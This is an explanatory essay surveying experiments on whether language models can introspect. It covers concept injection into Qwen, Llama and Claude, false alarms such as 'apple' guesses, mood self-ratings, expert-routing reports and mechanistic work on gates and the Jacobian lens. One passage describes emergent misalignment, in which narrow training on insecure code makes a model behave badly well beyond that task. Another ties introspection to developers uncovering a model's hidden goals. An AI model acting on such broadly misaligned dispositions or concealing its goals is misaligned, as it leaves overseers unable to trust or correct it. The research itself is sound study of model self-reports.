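In the main experiment, the steering was still on while the model answered, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched it off first. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the network processed a message and a fixed reply of empty brackets. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, supplied the words "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

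Every token up to that point was identical with and without the injection. The injection's only remaining trace was in the cached keys and values from the first two turns, so any effect on the answer had to come from there. This makes the experiment a clean test of whether a model's internal state affects its description of that state.

With a plain explanation of the setup, an injection barely affected the model's answer. Averaged over nine concepts, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. Someone sampling a thousand replies of each kind would expect two "yes" answers without an injection and three with one, and would reasonably conclude that the model noticed nothing.

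The researchers then added the document, which explained how a transformer can reach its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier vgel.me post on the same model, had reported the effect for single concepts. Injecting "cat" raised the probability from 0.15% to 0.52% without the document, and from 0.76% to 53% with it. Replacing the document with filler text of the same length gave only 4%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

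On factual questions with clear answers, injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors moved the answer about injection by 0.24 points on average across prompts, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. But on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the answers by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts by more than it shifted the answer about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be a push towards "yes" whenever the model is unsure.

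To see where the signal went, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the *logit lens*. It takes the table $U$ that converts the last layer's vector into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{p}_i^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}(U\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell})$$

The result is roughly what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. The gap between injected and normal runs appeared around layer 48 and was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. The pattern was the same with and without the document.

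According to vgel.me, the lens can mislead because $U$ is fitted to the last layer. The post also reports some rise in "yes" at late layers in runs without an injection. Still, the difference between runs with and without an injection shows that the network held information that its answer mostly left out. This may be because training taught the model to deny unusual abilities, or because claims to have them are unlikely in its pretraining text. The post reports no test of either explanation.

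### A connected report with the wrong details

Maes's definition of causal connection requires a *corresponding* change, so it matters whether the model can identify which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts, reshuffled between trials, and used the lens to read which number layer 62 favoured. If the injection only made words about cats more likely, there would be no reason to expect layer 62 to favour the right number.

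Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would convey $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Layer 62 conveyed 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, and one bit is enough to halve the list. With the document, the layer's top reading was "programming" on 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but also on 43% of all trials. The top reading was almost never correct for "cats" or "bread". Averaged over the nine concepts, it was correct about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. These readings come from inside the network, not from the model's statements, so they show what information a report could have used.

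How the researchers put the question made an enormous difference. They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the rate of "yes" after an injection and the rate of "no" without one, which is 50% for a model that can't tell the difference. The document had opposite effects on different models:

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
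| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" 97% of the time without an injection and, we can infer from these figures, only about 73% of the time with one. Reading that it could introspect evidently made Llama claim to do so regardless of its internal state.

The 32B model did best, at 84%, when the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and meaningless filler text replaced the document. A model might answer that question from the lingering concept alone, without sensing that anything had happened to it. Accurate information about introspection was evidently not essential, although an earlier abstract of the paper credited the improvement to it. Telling the 32B model, falsely, that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The 72B model reached its highest score,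 96.6%, with that false story and a poetic document.

When a model says "yes" to the false story, its answer depends on its state but misdescribes what happened. So Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", not that the network represents its state as a state. Their evidence fits a simpler account in which the injected concept persists in the cache and later layers read it.

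### From planted words to ordinary states

Concept injection does not occur during models' training, and Lindsey's main prompt includes a description of what to look for. Detection largely disappeared without that description. When Lindsey injected concepts into Opus 4.1 and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

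Even successful reports contain unverified claims. When the concept "constellations" was injected, Opus 4.1 reported Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly and said the thought felt artificially placed. The experiment confirms that the model noticed an injection and identified its concept. It can't confirm the vividness or the feeling, and the prompt's mention of injected thoughts may have encouraged these descriptions. The model also described emotional reactions after some injections, but Lindsey's design can't test whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

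The injected concepts were also mostly single words, whereas people want models to report goals and dispositions. A post on vgel.me tested something closer to these, *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly well beyond that task. Injecting a vector for the difference between the normal and misaligned versions of Qwen raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 5.3% with the document, which the post counted as detection.

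The later, larger study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not support that reading. On average, the vector raised the rate of "yes" answers by 2.0 percentage points for questions about injection and by 16.6 points for questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

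## Do these reports track a particular state or only something unusual?

A model that answers "yes" after an injection may have detected only that something was unusual, not what changed or where. If the download program's log contained only the line "setting changed" for each change to the delay, the log would be causally linked to the delay, but nobody could learn from it how long the program now waits. Maes's definition excludes such a log because changes to 10 and 20 seconds would produce the same line.

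Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it named the right concept, but a model could meet this criterion by saying "yes" because it detected only that something was unusual, and then naming the concept because of the steering.

### Mostly apples

If models faintly sensed the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald examined these mistakes by repeating Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%, but they named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was tested only 30 times on Qwen and 50 times on Llama,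 so the true false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both models. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. "Apple" may be Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives it a 97% probability when asked to "name a word". But the wording of the injection prompt can't be the whole explanation, because when Qwen read that prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer.

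Some of the "yes" answers were not about the model's own state. At many layers, injection made Qwen say "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where Qwen said "yes" clearly more often to the question about itself, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

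Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change how well models name an injected concept without changing how well they notice the injection. In Lindsey's prompt, the model replies "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. They replaced this reply with the name of a concept, such as "Bread.", and then injected the same concept. At every layer, seeing the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. Qwen's largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for noticing. Without an injection, the word never led either model to claim one.

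In another test, the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or later. This suggests that continued steering had been supplying many of the correct names. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so information about the concept may have reached the answer through the cache. These layers include the ones where its detection looked most genuine.

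Qwen often answered "yes" or "no" with its first token. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct names took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald think the model gives a default word unless the steering has had time to push it towards the right one. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice a real effect and then make up a plausible story about it.

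### Labels that the input gives away

A model might also seem to report a particular state when it is only responding to the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this objection to a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models labelled their own activations. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and record its activations $\mathbf{h}$.
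2. Choose a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the space of activations. One version used the direction that best separated unethical actions from harmless ones, and another used a direction along which the activations varied most.
3. Compute $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}$ for each sentence and sort the results into two groups, which become the labels.
4. In a new prompt, show the model some sentences with their labels and ask it to label another.

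Ji-An and colleagues took success at this task as evidence of introspection because the labels came from the model's own activations. But anyone who read the examples might notice that one label went with unkind actions, and could then label new sentences without knowing anything about the network.

Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical judgments before finding the direction. The labels still came from the activations, but they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. For the other version of the task, they trained simple classifiers on the word vectors that enter the first layer. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model.

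They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Models in that study predicted how strongly they held on to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The models chose among three levels, and Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

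These controls don't prove that the models relied on the input. The shuffled version may also be too hard, because we have no particular reason to expect a network to be able to report on a direction that plays no role in its computation. But when a classifier does just as well without access to the activations, a model's success is not evidence that it has read them.

### Odd prompts taken for injections

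Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's experiment tests access to something internal, because the model can't detect an injection from the text. But they object that "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added trials in which they told the model "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt and did not alter its activations.

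Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections, but they also frequently reported an injection on the "obsessed" trials. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

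With only two options, "injection" was arguably a reasonable answer to the odd prompt. An instruction to obsess over a concept does put that concept into the activations, and "no injection" would have suggested that nothing was going on. The third option removes this justification for answering "injection". Even so, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could represent its state well without knowing where the state came from, much as people can know that they are anxious without knowing why. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the stray "Bread." never caused a false alarm, which suggests that the models don't react to just anything odd. But that experiment used different models, and a single word probably disturbs later processing much less than an instruction to obsess over something.

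Passing the three-option test would still not satisfy Singh and colleagues. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable and causally connected to the state it monitors without representing it as a state. They compare this missing representation to what separates a reflective program from an ordinary one. A user deciding whether to believe the printed message would probably care less about the missing representation than about how little information the message contains.

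### Less certain rather than better informed

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 open models, proposes that injection just makes a model less confident in its answers, without the model detecting anything unusual. A model asked whether it detects an injected thought usually answers with a confident "no", so any loss of confidence makes "yes" more likely.

The analysis measures this using the log odds of the two answers:

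$$g = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A change in $g$ can be hard to see in the answers. An increase of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 88% if $g$ starts at −1, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% if it starts at −10. In the second case, a researcher who sampled a hundred answers would probably see no difference.

This weakens a common check, which is to ask factual questions under injection and see whether false "yes" answers increase. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, for example, answers to clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, while "yes" to the question about injection rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a change in $g$ of about 4.4. But if the probability of "yes" to a factual question rose from 0.001% to 0.2%, $g$ would change by 5.3. The small movement in percentage points therefore doesn't show that the factual questions were less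 affected.

The reanalysis subtracts the change in $g$ for factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", from the change for the question about injection. Averaged over the 14 models, the difference was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual models ranged from +4.14 to −2.83, so the average is a poor estimate for any one model. Answers to questions with a confident "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", tended to move towards "no", which fits a loss of certainty rather than a general push towards "yes". The pattern had exceptions, including Qwen-14B, which became *more* inclined after an injection to say that there hadn't been one.

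Another of its tests bears on whether the reports are specific. The prompt asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans, and the injected vector represented either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald found some evidence against the explanation that injection only makes models less certain. They used the logit lens to read Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B at intermediate layers. Injection raised the odds of "yes" for the question about injected thoughts, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 even when the model went on to answer "no". It lowered the odds of "yes" for simple factual questions. This doesn't strictly contradict the reanalysis, which measured the final output, but a mere loss of certainty should not have made the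 models surer that the answer to the factual questions was "no".

### What a bare alarm leaves unexplained

A *Latent Introspection* researcher, commenting on *Introspection or entropy?*, objected that the steering was still on while the models answered, which adds noise and can by itself make a model name the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the steering off before their model answered, and a late layer still favoured the right concept more often than chance.

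A signal that indicated only that something was unusual would not identify which concept the researchers had injected. But one layer of the model did carry some information about the particular concept, and a better prompt made more of it available. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of steering persist in the cache, not that an introspective process can use them.

Opus 4.1 and Pearson-Vogel's model both responded much less to random vectors than to real concept vectors of the same size, although a model that reacted to any disturbance should respond to random vectors too. What these models detect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The location of an injection may also be easier to report than its content, since the Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested could often identify which sentence had received one.

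The critics tested only open models, and the largest closed ones may be different. The most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best.

Shiller's December 2026 replication found that other explanations account for much of what open models do. Shiller argues that nobody should assume current training produces introspection, so researchers with access to the closed models now need to show that their models are different. This seems fair. Anthropic could, for example, inject "masquerades" into Claude and ask about oceans.

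### Rating a mood

Ordinary chatbot use doesn't involve injected thoughts, so it also matters whether models can report states that arise during a conversation. Anthropic's welfare assessments already have models rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale, as Martorell and Bianchi (2026) note in *Don't Ask*. They tested such ratings for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

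Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with another model that played the user. To measure happiness, the researchers had first told the model to act happy or sad and found the direction that separated the two sets of activations. A *probe score* gives the position of an activation along this direction. After each turn, they asked the model how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that they wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They took the rating to be the average digit, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

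$$r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

The probes seem to measure something real. When the researchers steered a model along one of these directions, a judge model could tell which of two replies was happier or more focused with a median accuracy of 82%.

Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell. The researchers also compared ratings with probe scores turn by turn, for 32 combinations of model and state. Probe scores from the reply just before the question correlated significantly and positively with the ratings in 13 combinations, and in those they explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Probe scores from the point where the model began its answer correlated this way in 19 combinations and explained 13.6% of the variation.

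Asking the model to rate its state moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that simply continued. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. A question can't alter activations already computed for earlier text, but it changes the state from which the model answers. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the ratings drew on the model's earlier state. Someone who asks how the model was feeling during the conversation therefore mostly gets a rating of its state while answering.

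Even so, the ratings were causally connected to the probed states. With the conversation unchanged, steering along the direction for a state shifted the model's rating of that state as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average effect for each state was between 0.9 and 2.1 points.

The ratings lacked specificity. A rating was linked more strongly to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and matching ratings to probes at random would give about 8. A finer comparison found that ratings were linked to their own probes somewhat more strongly than chance would predict. In one extreme case, Llama 8B's happiness rating had a link of 0.77 standard deviations with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for happiness. The models' self-ratings also rose and fell with their ratings of the *user's* mood, almost as much as with their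 ratings of "the assistant".

Martorell and Bianchi say that their probes may measure the emotion a model expresses rather than a separate inner state, but argue that a rating is still a poor measure if it doesn't even follow the emotion in the model's last reply. The models were small, though, and had to answer with a single number, without reasoning. Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state they were asked about.

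### Which expert processed "cat"?

Moods are hard to check because nobody has a definitive measure of them. In October 2026, Geiping's *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* examined internal states that can be measured exactly. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping's main example for language models involves the *mixture of experts*, a common design in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token.

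A typical question is which of layer 17's experts ranked highest for the word "cat" in the previous message. Some of the models have 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. The text doesn't show the answer, but software can record it. Asking the question doesn't change the answer, because the network has already processed the word.

Models can't normally answer such questions, so Geiping trained several open models to do so, mainly the 8-billion-parameter LFM2.5. The training covered twelve types of question, including how uncertain the model had been about the next token and from which layer onwards its top prediction had stayed the same. Training changes the network and therefore the right answers, so Geiping took each answer from the same run of the network that the training step used. To discourage models from simply memorising, for example, which expert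 usually processes the token "cat", Geiping gave less weight to questions that could be answered correctly from a table of usual answers.

The models learned to answer most types of question, but not what share of the routing weight the top expert had received. When further training changed the right answer, their reports mostly matched the new state. They could also answer questions about how words in their earlier answers about routing had been routed.

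This is far more specific than "something is off", but the models may not have been reading a record of what happened. Routing depends on the weights and the text so far, so a network could recompute which expert it would choose. Geiping allows for this, but also requires the report to change when the state changes but the text stays the same.

One test of that requirement used rounding errors, which can differ depending on whether the software processes a conversation alone or in a batch with others. When two experts are almost tied, this difference can change which one wins. The trained models correctly named one of the tied experts but did no better than chance at identifying which of them had won. This test may be unfairly hard because such models usually run several experts on each token. If the top two swap places, the same experts still run with almost the same weights, so the network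 may have hardly anything to detect.

Geiping also overrode the router directly, which the training had not included. The models with both stages of training reported the altered routing significantly more often than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. Their reports therefore depended partly on the actual routing, at least for some kinds of change.

### What an alarm is good for

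A model's "yes" could be useful even if it didn't identify a particular state, provided false alarms were rare. A smoke alarm is connected to fire and makes the same noise whether toast or a sofa is burning, but it is still useful because it prompts people to check. Similarly, a "yes" would be a reason to inspect the model's activations or rerun the task with a different prompt. The "obsessed" trials suggest that the cause will sometimes be in the prompt.

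A model can detect an injected thought and still misidentify it. Qwen tends to report apples whatever the thought was about, so a researcher would do better to act on the detection and disregard the concept it names. A drop in a model's happiness rating needs similar caution, because it may reflect a loss of interest or an effect of the question.

To justify trusting the name a report gives a state as well, a researcher would have to change one state at a time and check that only the report about that state changes. The test with oceans and masquerades does this for injected concepts. Martorell and Bianchi did only half of it for moods, because they steered each model along the direction for the state it was rating and not along the other three. The name matters most for a hidden goal, because a developer who learns only that something is wrong still has to find out what the model is trying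 to do.

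## What inside the network carries a state into a report?

Someone can check whether the download program's log follows its delay by changing the delay a hundred times and reading the log each time, or by finding the line of code that writes to the log. The code is better evidence, because it shows how the delay gets into the log and when it won't. If the program skips that line whenever the disk is full, a hundred trials on a disk with free space wouldn't reveal the problem.

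Injection experiments show that a report can depend on a state, but they don't show how. Critics can usually propose another route by which the injection produced the answer. Some researchers have therefore started looking for the mechanism inside the network that carries the state into the report. Nobody wrote this mechanism as code, so they have to change parts of the network and see whether the report changes.

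### The default answer is "no"

Macar and colleagues traced part of the path from internal state to report in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37, one at a time, and asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. The model reported detecting an injected thought on about 39% of these trials.

A single direction $\mathbf{d}$ that makes the model say "yes" can't fully explain which concept vectors it detects, although one direction did account for about 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts. Under this explanation, which is the simplest one, the model would detect a vector $\mathbf{v}$ whenever $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ exceeded some positive threshold. It could then never detect both $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$, because reversing the vector changes the sign of the product. The researchers tested this by injecting the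 difference between two concepts' vectors in both directions. When the model detected both concepts fairly often, it detected both versions of the difference in 23.3% of pairs.

They then reset one component at a time to the output it would have had without an injection. The largest effect came from layer 45, in the part of the layer that processes each position separately (the *MLP*). Resetting it lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. To break the MLPs down further, they used a stand-in made of features, much like the one used to trace the addition of 36 and 59. The path seems to run as follows:

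1. The injected vector activates features in the layers just after the injection. Macar and colleagues call these *evidence carriers*. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection grows in one particular direction. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and similar turns in informal text.
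2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of features, called *gates*, in layers 45 to 61. The gates push the model to answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything.
3. With the gates suppressed, the default "no" weakens and the model can answer "yes".

Resetting 200 gates to the activity they would have had without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no comparable effect. An injection therefore seems to work mainly by removing a "no", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes the model agree with everything.

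Naming the concept mostly depends on components other than the gates. The researchers started some of the model's replies with a claim to have detected a thought, so that it only had to say what the thought was about. Resetting the gates then lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This separation would explain how Qwen can detect an injection and then report apples.

The mechanism also helps explain why the model misses some injections. The model detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, yet removing the evidence carriers increased the activity of the most important gate for both concepts. The path therefore exists for "monuments", but the injection doesn't suppress the gate enough. The explanation is partial because that gate's activity correlated only weakly with detection across concepts (−0.23). With 4,500 features, the researchers could predict about 62% of the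 variation in detection.

### What post-training adds and hides

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, and the gate's response to injections was much weaker. To find out which stage of post-training produces the ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones, Macar and colleagues tested the published intermediate versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. A version trained to imitate example answers still lacked the ability. It appeared after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the network on two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

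Macar and colleagues then retrained the imitation-only version in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers, and subtracted each resulting model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate. Ordinary DPO gave a difference of +14.4 percentage points. Imitating only the preferred answers gave −13.5, which means the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there was one. Reversing the preferences gave −21.8. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, since every type of data they tried was sufficient to some extent and none was necessary. The comparison between a better and a worse answer seems to be what matters, but they could not say why.

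This result suggests that a path from a state to a report can arise as a by-product of training, at least for the artificial state that an injection creates. This could happen even if sceptics are right to doubt that ordinary training would reward introspection.

Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability by teaching models to refuse, which makes them less likely to report a detection. Macar and colleagues found further evidence of a hidden ability by training a single *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of layer 29's MLP on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report correctly whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. On 100 concepts not used in training, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the model still had no false alarms. The rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept rose by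 54.7 points.

The vector was the same whether or not a concept was injected, and whatever the concept was, so it can't have carried information about a particular trial. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector made the model use it. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly induces a more assertive style of reporting. But once it was in place, the gates contributed less and features in later layers contributed more, so it may not simply have strengthened the original pathway. Either way, the detection rate under an ordinary prompt can greatly underestimate what a network could report.

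### Whether to report, and which position

A stand-in may compute things differently from the network it replaces, so *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's own *attention heads*. These are the units within each attention component that separately gather information from earlier positions.

Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They took the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no earlier output of its own to draw on. A general push towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose among ten labels.

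Three small open models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, though the results depended on the labels. With digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time. The researchers also used the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round, so accuracy would probably be lower for randomly chosen concepts.

They found two groups of heads. The *gate heads*, 32 in the middle layers, influence whether the model names a position. When the researchers reset these heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The *router heads*, just one or two in a later layer, influence which position the model names. An injection makes them attend more to the token immediately after the affected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate, that candidate usually became the most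 common answer.

To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. They put both into a run with no injection. When the model named a position, it was usually the router's:

| Model | Named the right position in ordinary tests | Named the router heads' position | Named the gate heads' position |
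|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, router outputs from an injected run could not fully restore the reports. A network can therefore carry information about where a change occurred even when the model answers "none".

The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. As in any attention head, their queries have to match the keys at earlier positions. For the concepts that Zou and colleagues' models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the other concepts, but the queries responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. So a large change can go unreported if the gate heads' queries don't match it.

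Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much, which seems to conflict with this, but the two studies used different tasks. Zou and colleagues injected at one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the answer. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues largely followed, the injection continues through the answer, and the MLPs there can respond to it directly. The two studies also use "gate" differently. Macar and colleagues' gates push towards "no" and have to be suppressed, while Zou and colleagues' gate heads can push the model either way depending on their outputs.

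### A preference stored too late to report

Preferences learned in training are a more ordinary kind of state than injected vectors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. Each character has five random weights $p_i$ for attributes such as noise and price, and the model learned to pick the product with the higher score:

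$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the product's value for attribute $i$, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model what weights the character would use and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

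Early in training, the model chose well, and the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones. But its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau removed the effects of training from one layer after another and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They also tried to produce the same shift deliberately in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but it reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

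This might help because of the order of the layers. The researchers hypothesize that if a preference first has an effect near the top, it can still change a choice but comes too late for the lower layers that put preferences into words.

To test whether accurate models use much the same components to choose and to report, researchers made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to each task, then measured the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

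This method can pick out accurate reporters without anyone reading their reports. But every accurate model in the comparison came from the later version of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so other differences between the two versions might have contributed to the result. The choices and the reports also came from separate conversations, so the model could not use activations from its choices when it produced its reports. Any connection between the two tasks had to run through the preference stored in the weights. Such a report can be right about what the model tends to do without being based on any particular decision.

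### The Jacobian lens

To find out what form a state takes when a model can put it into words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked backwards from the words. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates what an activation generally disposes a model to say, now or later in the text. It begins with an average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_j^{L}}{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}}\right] \quad (j \ge i)$$

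The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}$ is, as before, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{h}_j^{L}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one.
- The fraction is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It gives the rate at which each entry of $\mathbf{h}_j^{L}$ would change if someone slightly changed each entry of $\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}$.
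- $\mathbb{E}$ means averaging these tables over many positions in a thousand samples of text, which leaves one table, $J_\ell$, for each layer.

To read an activation $\mathbf{h}$ at layer $\ell$, the researchers multiply it by that layer's table and convert the result into probabilities for words:

$$\operatorname{lens}(\mathbf{h}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(U\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\big)$$

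The norm function rescales the vector as the network does before its output, then $U$ and softmax turn it into a ranked list of words, as in the network's last step. Leaving out $J_\ell$ would give the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. The averaging matters because an activation may affect the next word for reasons peculiar to one text, and the average mostly keeps effects that recur across texts.

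Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its *J-lens vector*. The *J-space* is the set of activations formed by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in any positive amounts. Without the limit, almost any activation would qualify, because there are more J-lens vectors than entries in an activation. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match that such a combination can give. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests, this part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations at any layer.

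When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they injected the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, then began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model said "lightning" when it reached the point in the reply where the thought had to be named, and not before.

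### A small part of each concept does the reporting

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change a report, but other parts of the activations might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with Lindsey's subtraction recipe, which doesn't use the lens, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

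They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

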